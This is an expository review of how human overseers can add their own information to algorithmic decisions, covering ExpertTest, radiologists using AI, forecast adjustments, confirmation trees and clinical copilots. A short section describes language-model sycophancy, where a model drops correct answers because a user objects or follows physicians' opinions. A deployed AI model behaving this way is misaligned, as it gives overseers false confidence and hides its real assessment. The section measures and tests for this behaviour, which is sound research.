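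4. Repeat step 3 many times and find τ, the share of swapped data sets with a lower loss than the real one. A further coin toss decides whether a tie counts.

A low τ means that swapped predictions rarely do as well as the real ones, which is unlikely if the expert has no information beyond the entries.

Suppose the bank asks an officer to predict whether each of 40 loans will be repaid. It has already decided to make all 40, so it will learn how each one turns out. The loans form 20 pairs of applicants with identical entries, and she gets 30 of the 40 predictions right. In 14 of the pairs, swapping her two predictions would not change the number of errors, because she made the same prediction for both applicants or both loans ended the same way. In the other six, one applicant defaulted, the other repaid, and she predicted both correctly. Swapping her predictions in one of these pairs would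 raise her errors from 10 to 12.

A swapped data set therefore matches her 10 errors only if the coin leaves all six pairs unswapped, a 1 in 64 chance. Suppose this happens in two of 100 swapped data sets. If the bank cautiously counts both ties against her, τ is 2/100, or 0.02. An officer who knew nothing beyond the entries would get a result this low at most 3% of the time (0.02 plus 1/101, a correction for using only 100 swapped data sets). The bank could reasonably conclude that she knows something more. Any model that uses only the entries must give both applicants in a pair the same prediction, so it would get one wrong in each of the six pairs.

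The result doesn't show what the officer knows or how much it is worth. Its meaning also depends on what the bank uses as X. If X is the full set of entries, no model trained on those entries could replace her information. If X is only the current model's prediction, she adds something to that model, but a better model might find the same information in the entries.

A negative result is weak evidence unless there are many pairs. In one simulation, each pair contained one outcome of each kind, and the expert matched her predictions to them correctly 70% of the time. ExpertTest detected her information in about half of the runs with 20 pairs and in about 80% of those with 40.

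### Pairs that do not quite match

Few applicants have identical entries. If one member of a pair has slightly larger debts, the officer may predict default for that reason, and larger debts may make default more likely. Her predictions then beat the swapped ones even though she used only the file, and the test result may wrongly suggest that she has knowledge from outside it.

Alur and colleagues work out how much protection against such false alarms remains:

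chance of a false alarm ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1)

Here α is the threshold for τ, *L* is the number of pairs and *K* is the number of swapped data sets. ε measures the mismatch. If the officer had used only the entries, each pair would have some true probability that her two predictions fell the other way round, and ε is the largest gap between that probability and one-half. With identical pairs, ε is zero and the middle term disappears. In the example with 20 pairs, an ε of just 0.01 (a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50, for example) raises the limit from 3% to 21%.

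This is an upper limit, and the actual rate of false alarms may be far lower. But the bank can't calculate ε without knowing how the officer makes her predictions, so it has to judge whether the pairs are similar enough. Adding more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but it also forces the bank to use worse matches. When ExpertTest paired all 500 cases in a simulation where the expert had no private information, it raised a false alarm every time. Alur and colleagues therefore advise choosing the number of pairs carefully, and suggest other tests of independence for data with many entries per case.

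### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who arrived at three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient. Physicians can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine items such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

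The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or discharge followed by a return with bleeding within 30 days. They compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits | Share of other patients whom the rule discharges |
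|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is arguably better than the physicians. With a threshold of 1 or 2, the hospital would admit nearly as many of the patients in danger as the physicians do, and fewer of the rest. A threshold of 7 is the most accurate, but no hospital would want to use it, because more than a quarter of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome would be sent home.

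ExpertTest nevertheless found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items, 44 pairs differed in both the physicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. In 42 of these, the physicians admitted the patient who had an adverse outcome and discharged the other, and in the remaining two they did the reverse. A split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance (*p* < 0.001). The finding does not depend on how the two kinds of error are weighted, because swapping the decisions within any of the 44 pairs adds or removes one error of each kind.

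Physicians might know, for example, that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores blood thinners, and the patient's electronic record may not list them either. But the test can't show whether physicians relied on something the patient told them or on something in the record that the score leaves out, which a hospital could give to a better algorithm. The score also rounds its inputs, so physicians might just have looked at the exact haemoglobin value. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the unrounded values. No two patients were then identical, but in the 1,000 closest pairs, the physicians were right in 36 of the 42 that affected the result.

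More seriously, the physicians' decisions may have influenced the outcomes. A patient at home can't have an urgent procedure in hospital, so admission itself could make a recorded adverse outcome more likely. Patients who went home and later bled again may also have gone to another hospital system, so their discharge would look correct in the data. Both problems would make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that both are limited here because a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure and the data include returns within the same hospital system. The problems would also have to be large to account for a difference of forty-two against two.

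The hospital would next want to know which patients benefit from a physician's judgement. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) found that exact matching can't identify them. The researchers sorted 2,893 of the same patients into groups with identical values on the nine items and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. That is enough to show that physicians add information on average, but not for which patients. When the researchers grouped patients by total score instead, the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below 2. This comparison has more patients per group, but it only shows that physicians improve on this particular score.

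### How often context should matter in theory

ExpertTest needs a record of past predictions and outcomes. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) instead ask what to expect in general. In their model, an algorithm sees a large share of each person's characteristics, the same ones for everybody. A human evaluator sees a smaller share, but those characteristics can differ from person to person, because a conversation can turn to whatever is unusual about someone. The value of context is the most a person could gain if the human saw the best selection of characteristics for that person instead of only standard ones such as test results.

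Their main theorem states that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics grows. It rests on two assumptions:

- The person has no idea in advance how any non-standard characteristic affects the outcome. Relabelling the characteristics, or switching "yes" and "no", would leave the person's expectations unchanged.
- Adding characteristics gives more ways to describe a case without making the outcome easier to predict.

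A rough calculation shows why the value shrinks. Suppose that patients differ in 20 yes-or-no characteristics, all non-standard, that each possible profile has a severity drawn independently at random, and that a doctor can learn any two characteristics. About 262,000 profiles still fit the patient after that, and the doctor's estimate is their average severity. Averaging over so many profiles means the estimate typically moves by only about 1/500 of the standard deviation in severity. The doctor has only 211 possible selections, and even the most favourable one shifts the estimate by less than 1% of a standard deviation on average.

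For someone who wants an accurate evaluation, the number of characteristics the evaluator sees matters more than choosing the right ones. If the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm 90%, the algorithm is the better choice once there are at least 14 characteristics in total, under a mild condition on how the person's payoff depends on the evaluation. The human is the better choice for someone who dislikes risk and gains or loses directly by the evaluation, such as a worker whose wage depends on it, because an evaluation based on less information varies less.

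The first assumption fails in the cases people usually cite in favour of human judgement. Iakovlev and Liang open with an example from the surgeon Atul Gawande, in which a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema next week. Anyone who knows the person has a broken leg will predict better than the formula, but only because everybody already knows how a broken leg affects someone's plans. The loan officer likewise knows why parental leave matters.

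Iakovlev and Liang allow for this. A patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and telling a doctor can be very useful. Context can also remain valuable when only a few characteristics matter and the human can learn all of them. The second assumption matters less, because the theorem still holds if outcomes become more predictable with more characteristics.

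The model also leaves out information that the algorithm could never obtain, for instance because of privacy rules, and it assumes that both evaluators draw correct conclusions from what they see. It therefore can't show that officers or doctors have little to contribute, but it does give a reason to doubt that an open-ended conversation will usually turn up something important. An interface might do better to ask the officer for specific kinds of facts whose effect on repayment she can explain.

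### Giving radiologists the clinical history

A more direct way to measure the value of context is to give it to some experts and withhold it from others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists, whose assessments are now public as the Collab-CXR data set. The radiologists gave the probability that a chest X-ray showed each of a range of conditions. They always saw the image, and the researchers varied two additions separately:

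| | No clinical history | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI predictions** | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| **AI predictions** | X-ray and AI | X-ray, history and AI |

The clinical history contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system was trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays but had no access to such histories, which are hard to obtain for training. Every radiologist worked under more than one experimental condition. In one version of the experiment, they saw each case under all four, with at least two weeks between viewings. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

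The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and the radiologists moved their probabilities towards the system's. The predictions improved assessments when the system was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made confident radiologists' assessments worse.

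The radiologists had useful information that the system lacked, but combining it with the system's predictions did not lead to a gain. An extra prediction would either help someone who combined the two correctly or make no difference, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes in how they combined them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues modeled how the radiologists changed their minds, and the model that best fit the data included two errors by the radiologists. They gave the AI prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image.

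To see how the second error works, suppose half of a group of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray that makes the probability 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The system responds to the same shadow and also reports 80%. If the two judgments were independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But the system has added no new evidence, so the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who reports 94% has counted the shadow twice, and she may then dismiss a detail in the clinical history that should make her doubt the diagnosis.

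Of the two errors, only treating related evidence as independent can make the assisted radiologist worse than the unassisted one. Giving a good prediction too little weight wastes some of its value, but Agarwal and colleagues show that AI assistance would still always improve the diagnosis if this were the only error. They calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the system alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, so training could be worthwhile.

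Later analyses of the data looked at which radiologists gain from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) measured accuracy on 15 findings as how often the radiologists' probabilities fell on the same side of 50% as the expert panel's. Averaged over cases with and without the clinical history, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error for every 19 made without AI. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because in one version of the experiment, radiologists saw the AI prediction only when they reviewed a case for the second time. The reanalysis therefore leaves the original conclusion about the average largely unchanged.

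It is less clear who benefits. Martin reports that Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 of the radiologists and found no consistent link between how well they did alone and how much AI helped them. With all 227, Martin found that less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, but the link fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052). The link became clearer after Martin accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate than equally well-calibrated peers gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated than equally accurate peers gained 0.49 points more.

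The calibration result suggests that people use advice better when they know how reliable they are themselves, which would matter for oversight if it held up. But the result is fragile. It narrowly misses significance if every radiologist counts equally (*p* = 0.054), and misses it by more under a stricter measure of calibration that compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence (*p* = 0.24). The simpler measure gives a perfect score to a radiologist who is overconfident about half of her diagnoses and equally underconfident about the rest, even though she has little idea which to doubt.

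How the system presents its prediction may also affect whether people use what they know. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should optimise this presentation. It cites an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022), who found that people could do better when they were told that the system had left a case to them but were not shown its prediction.

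If a bank runs ExpertTest on predictions its officers made before seeing the model's recommendation, it learns only what they knew at that point. It can run the test again on the decisions they make after seeing the recommendation. If the second test has enough pairs and swapping decisions between identical applicants no longer makes the results worse, the officers' knowledge has probably stopped influencing their decisions.

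## Adding the overseer's information to the system's answer

An overseer who has information the system lacks still has to work it into the decision. The radiologists had information from the clinical histories that the AI lacked, but they combined their own information badly with its predictions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person in this position and shows that the effect of a recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

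The overseer can enter what she knows through an interface instead of combining it with the system's answer in her head. The interface can accept this information in several forms, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Route | What the overseer enters | How the interface uses it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Her own decision or figure | It replaces the system's | Her errors replace the parts the system had right |
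| Stated adjustment | How far her extra information should move the system's figure | An algorithm weighs it by how useful past adjustments were | She adjusts for something the system already counts |
| Independent judgement | Her own answer, given before she sees the system's | A fixed rule or a statistical model combines the two | The fact behind her answer gets lost |
| Typed facts | What she knows, in ordinary words | A language model reads it with the file and answers again | She leaves out something important, or the model follows her opinion instead of the fact |

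### Overriding the output

An override works for the loan officer who knows about the parental leave, at least for that one applicant. It works less well when the output is a number, because her figure replaces the system's whole estimate, including the parts she has no extra information about.

People often compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that they do this naively, averaging the two with the same weights every time, whether or not they have valuable extra information. Suppose an algorithm predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes, and a surgeon with no special knowledge of the case would guess 100. Weighting the two equally moves the forecast to 110 for no good reason, so her guess gets too much weight. If she instead knows of a complication that will add 30 minutes to the algorithm's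 prediction, equal weighting adds only 15, so her prediction gets too little weight.

A cap or floor is a more limited kind of override. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of software that recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager knows the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she caps the price at $5.00. If the software had recommended less than $5.00, the cap would have made no difference.

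Their mathematical analysis shows that such a cap usually doesn't help if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the manager's rule does not. It can help if the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data. Some field evidence fits these conditions. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in which merchants' changes to a planning system's advice lowered profits overall but raised them for growing products with little sales history. They also cite a study of a child maltreatment hotline where staff were more likely to override a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong.

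### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

An expert's forecast can also serve as an input to the algorithm. *Is Expert Input Valuable? (2019)* tested this using a hospital's data to predict how long operations would take. Models that combined physicians' forecasts with the data predicted best, so the physicians knew something that the data did not capture. Simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts did about as well.

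Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, proposed asking a surgeon how much an algorithm should change its forecast of an operation's length to account for information that she has and it doesn't use. They call her answer a private information adjustment. A hospital would normally ask her how long the operation will take, and Ibrahim, Kim and Tong call that answer a direct forecast.

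Asking a surgeon for a direct forecast makes her estimate the routine part of the operation again, which the algorithm has already estimated better. Because people are inconsistent, her estimate of that part contains random errors, which obscure the information only she has. Without random errors, her direct forecast would be as useful as asking her how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast, because the algorithm could subtract its own forecast from hers to recover the adjustment.

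For example, suppose the algorithm predicts 120 minutes. The surgeon has operated on this patient before and knows that scar tissue will add 30 minutes, so the best forecast is 150. If she is asked for a direct forecast, she underestimates the routine part at 100 minutes and answers 130, so the algorithm receives a figure only 10 minutes above its own. She answers +30 if she is asked instead for an adjustment to the algorithm's prediction.

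The algorithm shouldn't accept either answer in full, because both contain errors. If *V* is the variance of the effects that only the surgeon knows about, and *N* is the variance of the random error in her answer, the best weight on her information is:

weight = *V* ÷ (*V* + *N*)

The variance of the remaining error is *VN* ÷ (*V* + *N*). Suppose the effects she knows about have a standard deviation of 20 minutes (*V* = 400), and her random error has a standard deviation of 20 minutes for the routine part and 10 minutes for the special circumstances. If all of these are independent and average zero, *N* is 400 + 100 = 500 for a direct forecast, which gets a weight of 0.44, and 100 for an adjustment, which gets a weight of 0.8. For the patient with scar tissue, the direct forecast moves the prediction to about 124 minutes, and the adjustment moves it to 144.

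Over many operations, the typical errors (standard deviations, leaving out anything that neither the surgeon nor the algorithm could foresee) would be as follows.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's forecast replaces the algorithm's | 22.4 minutes |
| Algorithm alone | 20.0 minutes |
| Algorithm weighs the surgeon's forecast | 14.9 minutes |
| Surgeon's adjustment added in full | 10.0 minutes |
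| Algorithm weighs the surgeon's adjustment | 8.9 minutes |

The surgeon is less accurate than the algorithm here, but her information still helps. The benefit of changing the question depends on where her errors come from. If she estimated the routine part perfectly, both questions would lead to an error of 8.9 minutes. If her errors in judging the special circumstances had a standard deviation of 40 minutes instead of 10, the choice of question would hardly matter, with errors of 18.3 and 17.9 minutes.

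Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved that the advantage behaves this way in their models and found support for it in controlled experiments. Their participants were students and online workers, so the experiments don't show that surgeons would answer the second question just as well.

The expert also needs to know what information the algorithm already uses before adjusting its output. If the hospital's model includes the patient's weight and the surgeon adds ten minutes because the patient is heavy, the forecast counts the weight twice. An interface could reduce this risk by listing the model's inputs beside the question. The question works best when the output is in units the expert thinks in. Surgeons think in minutes, but a loan officer has little idea how many points parental leave should add to a credit score. She would do better to correct the income entry and let the model recalculate.

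### Adjusted forecasts in business

Companies have adjusted algorithmic forecasts by hand for decades. Typically, software predicts each product's sales and a manager changes some of the figures. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviewed the research on this practice and found that its effects vary widely, often amounting to a small net improvement that takes many working hours.

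The size and direction of an adjustment affect whether it improves a forecast. In a UK pharmaceutical company studied by Fildes and Goodwin (2021), large downward adjustments made forecasts more accurate. Upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. In an earlier study of a UK healthcare company, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that large adjustments improved forecasts more often than small ones. The managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts and improved accuracy overall, but they tended to be too optimistic.

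Small adjustments may do so poorly because managers often make them without real information. An adjustment improves a forecast only if actual sales end up beyond the midpoint between the old figure and the new one. If a manager raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,020, sales must exceed 1,010. When the original forecast is unbiased and sales vary around it with a standard deviation of 100, the chance of that is about 46%, so a manager with no real information will make the forecast worse slightly more often than better. But few managers would cut a forecast from 1,000 to 700 without a definite reason, such as a cancelled contract. Optimism could explain why upward adjustments do worse than downward ones.

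Managers also adjust forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. According to Feddersen's review, managers can adjust a forecast to show that they have checked it, and departments may push figures up or down to suit their own plans. Managers at the pharmaceutical company saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts partly because colleagues liked smooth curves. An algorithm that learned from such adjustments would have to identify which ones added information.

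The same review cites evidence that managers have plenty to contribute. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared experts' forecasts with statistical ones in five companies. The two were about equally accurate, and combining them improved accuracy. Managers' forecasts accounted for an average of 25% of the variation that the models left unexplained. Edmundson and colleagues (1988) found that knowledge of the particular product made forecasts significantly more accurate, but general knowledge of the industry did not.

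Less specific information is riskier. In an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2011), participants kept acting on rumours about future sales. The rumours were right only 62.5% of the time and indicated the direction of a change but not its size. A form with fields for the fact behind an adjustment and how the manager knows it would at least distinguish a cancelled contract from a rumour.

Feddersen tested whether a more transparent interface would help online workers adjust forecasts of real Walmart sales. Each used one of three designs. The first showed only the forecast. The second split it into its trend, weekly cycle, yearly cycle and special events, and the third also let participants change these components. Showing the components reduced harmful adjustments, but letting people change them led to the worst adjustments overall. Participants were most satisfied with the design that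 showed only the forecast.

The third design invited people to redo the algorithm's work, such as estimating the weekly cycle, instead of asking only for information the algorithm lacked. Participants also had little training, and their responses suggested that the detail could overwhelm them. Experienced planners might cope better with it.

### Using human judgement only where it predicts the outcome

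An expert may know much more than the system about some cases and nothing extra about others. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for learning from past cases which are which. ExpertTest could not identify the patients for whom physicians' extra information mattered. The new method replaces ExpertTest's pairs of identical cases with larger groups of cases that look the same to any model the organisation could realistically use.

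The method takes a set of past cases with the entries, the outcomes and the expert's predictions, and works as follows:

1. Choose the class of models to compete against, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain design.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no model in that class can predict the outcome to any useful degree.
3. In each group, fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's prediction.
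4. For a new case, find its group and apply that group's formula to the expert's prediction.

Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in the class, the covariance between its prediction and the outcome *Y* is close to zero:

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α

Here *X* stands for the entries and α is a small tolerance. A model may still be very useful for deciding which group a case belongs to, but it can't help any further within that group.

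Suppose a bank's method finds two groups of 100 applicants, and 70 people in each group repaid. An officer predicted repayment for half of each group.

| | Officer predicted repayment | Officer predicted default |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 45 of 50 repaid | 25 of 50 repaid |
| Second group | 35 of 50 repaid | 35 of 50 repaid |

In the first group, the method replaces the general figure of 70% with 90% or 50%, depending on the officer's prediction. This reduces the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. In the second group, applicants repay at the same rate whatever she predicts, so the formula gives her prediction a weight of zero and every applicant stays at 70%.

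Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, the method beats every model in the chosen class by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)², where *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction, minus 2α to allow for imperfect grouping. In the bank's first group, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, which matches the fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The guarantee also covers very complicated models, provided the bank includes them in the class when it forms the groups.

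In an X-ray task, the algorithms were at least as accurate as the physicians on average, but physicians' judgement could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The method could identify these patients in advance. Human judgement also added a good deal on cases where several models agreed, so a rule that sends a case to a person only when models disagree would miss those cases.

The method can use written notes as well as predictions, if another model converts the notes into a number. But its basic form assumes that predictions don't affect what happens. It also needs outcomes for all kinds of cases, and a bank has none for the applicants it declined. Rare facts are also hard to learn from past cases. If only one applicant in 500 is returning from parental leave, the officer's knowledge of it will hardly affect the covariance in any group, and the formula may leave out her input in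 the one case where she is certain. She would still need a way to report that fact or override the result.

### Keeping the judgements independent

A much simpler design, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*, needs no training data or discussion. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

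The researchers compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using 10 existing data sets that covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, reviews and rearrest. The data sets contained about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, the researchers calculated what the tree would have decided with the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

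The tree usually did better even when people received explanations with the advice. Four of the data sets included people who had received such explanations, in 16 versions overall. The tree did better than people given 11 of these versions, about the same as those given two, and worse than those given three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

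The advantage came from cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

| First person and AI disagree | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer when the AI disagreed with them. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of these disagreements, whereas the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71%. But when the AI was wrong and the person was right, people with advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker supported the right answer only 47% of the time. The tree gains overall because the AI was right on 77% of all cases.

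The tree raises average accuracy by making better use of a good system, but it also lets more of the system's errors through, which is a serious drawback for oversight. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice and 17 points less often than people without AI. If missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct output, ordinary advice could still be the better choice.

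The trade-off also appears in the loan officer's figures. She was right on 640 of the 800 cases where the system was right and on 120 of the 200 where it was wrong. If a second officer had the same accuracy in each group and made errors independently of the first, the tree would get 768 of the 800 and 72 of the 200 right. When the officer receives advice instead, the figures are 740 and 80. The tree would therefore raise total accuracy from 82% to 84%, and it would need a second officer in 28% of cases.

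The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because it uses a second person and the advice condition does not. Across the 10 data sets, the tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would let the advised person consult a colleague equally often. The tree did about one to three points worse than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third of participants, and 5.6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for tiebreaking. They did not run the tree live, so nobody knows whether people would judge less carefully if they expected someone else to settle disagreements.

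Even so, independent judgement is the main alternative to the interactive designs, because it improves accuracy without requiring anyone to recognise bad advice. Anyone proposing an interface for questioning or debating with the system should have to show that it does better than independent judgement for the same amount of human time. None of the experiments on loans, admissions or diagnosis described so far made that comparison.

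Many overseers can't use the tree at all:

- The first person must be able to judge the case without help. An officer with ten minutes and three years of bank statements can't.
- The answers must be easy to compare. All 10 data sets involved choices between two options, and with five possible diagnoses, all three judgements might differ. Two reports or pieces of code almost never match.
- A second person must be available before the decision is due, which rules out many urgent decisions and most steps taken by an agent.
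- People must be clearly better than chance at the task.

The tree also leaves out the overseer's context, because she enters an answer without the fact behind it. The loan officer who remembers the phone call votes to approve, and the model votes to decline. The second officer sees only a file in which income fell by half, so she may well agree with the model. Letting the first officer add the leave to the file would fix this without telling the second officer how anyone had voted.

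### Typing facts into a language model

A language model can take the fact itself as plain text. The officer types that the applicant was on parental leave and has returned to her old salary of €40,000, and the model reads this along with the file and makes a new recommendation. The officer needs no special form and can mention things the designers didn't foresee. However, the model gives the fact no fixed weight, so neither the officer nor the bank can predict how much difference it will make.

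The quality of the new answer is limited by what the overseer types. If she writes "she was on leave last year" but leaves out that the applicant has returned to work, the model has to guess the applicant's current income. The formula used earlier would decline the applicant at €20,000 and approve her at €40,000. A language model might assume either figure without including it in the answer. The overseer may leave out the return to work because it seems obvious to her, or because she doesn't know that the decision depends on it. An interface can reduce this problem by showing which figures the model used, or by having the model ask for missing information.

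The model may also respond to the officer's opinion when it should respond only to her facts. Developers call this sycophancy. One form, which Blandfort and Pawar measured, is abandoning a right answer because the user objects. GPT-4 showed a related behaviour when its analysis followed the physicians' diagnoses.

In the original example of 1,000 loans, the officer refused 140 recommendations, of which 80 were wrong and 60 were right. Suppose she instead objects to all 140 and accepts the system's next answer each time. A model that changes its answer too easily when she objects adds nothing to her own judgement.

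| How often the system reverses its answer | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never | 800 |
| After every objection | 820 |
| After half of all objections, whether its answer was right or wrong | 810 |
| After 75% of objections to wrong answers and 50% of objections to right ones | 830 |
| Only when its answer was wrong | 880 |

If the system reverses its answer whenever the overseer objects, the result is the same as with an override button. To do better, it has to reverse wrong answers much more often than right ones. If it reverses both equally often, her objection is still correct in only 80 of 140 cases, or 57%, after a reversal, but the reversal may make her feel much surer than that.

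A bank could test for this before giving the tool to its officers. It would run four versions of the same file many times each: unchanged, with a new fact, with an objection but no fact, and with an irrelevant fact. If the recommendation changes in 18 of 20 runs with the parental leave and in two of 20 with a bare objection, the model is probably responding to the fact. If it changes in 15 of 20 runs with a bare objection, the officer's disapproval alone may explain most of the effect. The interface can also keep the officer's opinion out of the model's input by asking her only for facts, then starting a new session with the amended file.

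### Capturing context from a consultation

An overseer who is busy with a client or patient may have no time to type, but a system that listens to the conversation can pick up context without extra work from her. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested such a system with 13 family physicians in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The assistant transcribed each conversation live, displayed possible diagnoses with short reasons, and suggested further questions and physical examinations. It had access only to what came up in the conversation, not to the written case.

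The physicians submitted up to three diagnoses for each patient. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (95% interval for the difference, 2.7 to 22.6 points). The first diagnosis on the list was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, but this difference was not significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer, or 35 seconds on average.

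The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let physicians look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller. An exploratory analysis found large gains on the hardest cases and a loss of nearly eight points on the easiest quarter. One listed affiliation is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The trial controlled for overreliance unusually well because the assistant also produced suggestions in the consultations without AI, where the physicians couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching first diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who didn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the case misled them and the assistant in the same way. Without the hidden suggestions, the whole 55.8% might have looked like overreliance. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically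 significant (interval −2.7 to 36.8), so it is unclear from the trial how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

Its raw counts give some reason for concern that visible suggestions may have displaced physicians' own ideas. Physicians' first diagnoses were right in 79 consultations with the assistant, and 73 of these matched a correct suggestion. Without the assistant, the figures were 61 and 47. If the remaining correct diagnoses all came from cases where the suggestion was wrong, physicians were right in only 6 of 51 such cases with the assistant, compared with 14 of 47 without it. This is a rough calculation from small numbers.

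An assistant that listens to the consultation can still lack information. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Some of those errors may have occurred because the physician never asked a question that would have revealed the decisive symptom, although the trial did not separate these from errors of reasoning. The assistant's prompts for further questions were meant to fill such gaps, but physicians who used the assistant saw them together with its diagnoses. A third group that saw only the prompts would show whether the assistant can help physicians gather information without steering them towards its own diagnosis.

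## Deciding when the system should ask the overseer

An overseer who types facts into a system has to work out which ones it lacks. A system that asks clarifying questions spares her that work, but every question takes her time, so the system needs a rule for when to ask.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Asking pays if:

(chance of error without the answer − chance of error with it) × cost of an error > cost of the question

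Suppose a wrong loan decision creates 100 minutes of work for the bank, and a question takes the officer 5 minutes to answer. If her answer cuts the chance of an error from 0.30 to 0.10, it saves 20 minutes of work on average, so asking saves the bank 15 minutes overall. If her answer cuts the chance only from 0.12 to 0.10, it saves 2 minutes on average, so asking wastes 3 minutes overall.

How much asking reduces errors depends on what the officer is likely to know. Of every 100 applicants whose income has halved, say 30 were on leave and are back on full pay, so the bank should lend to them. A system that declines all 100 without asking is wrong about 30. If the officer knows about the leave in 20 of those 30 cases, asking her reduces the errors to 10. At another branch, where 12 in 100 were on leave and the officer knows about two of them, asking would prevent only two errors, so it isn't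 worth doing.

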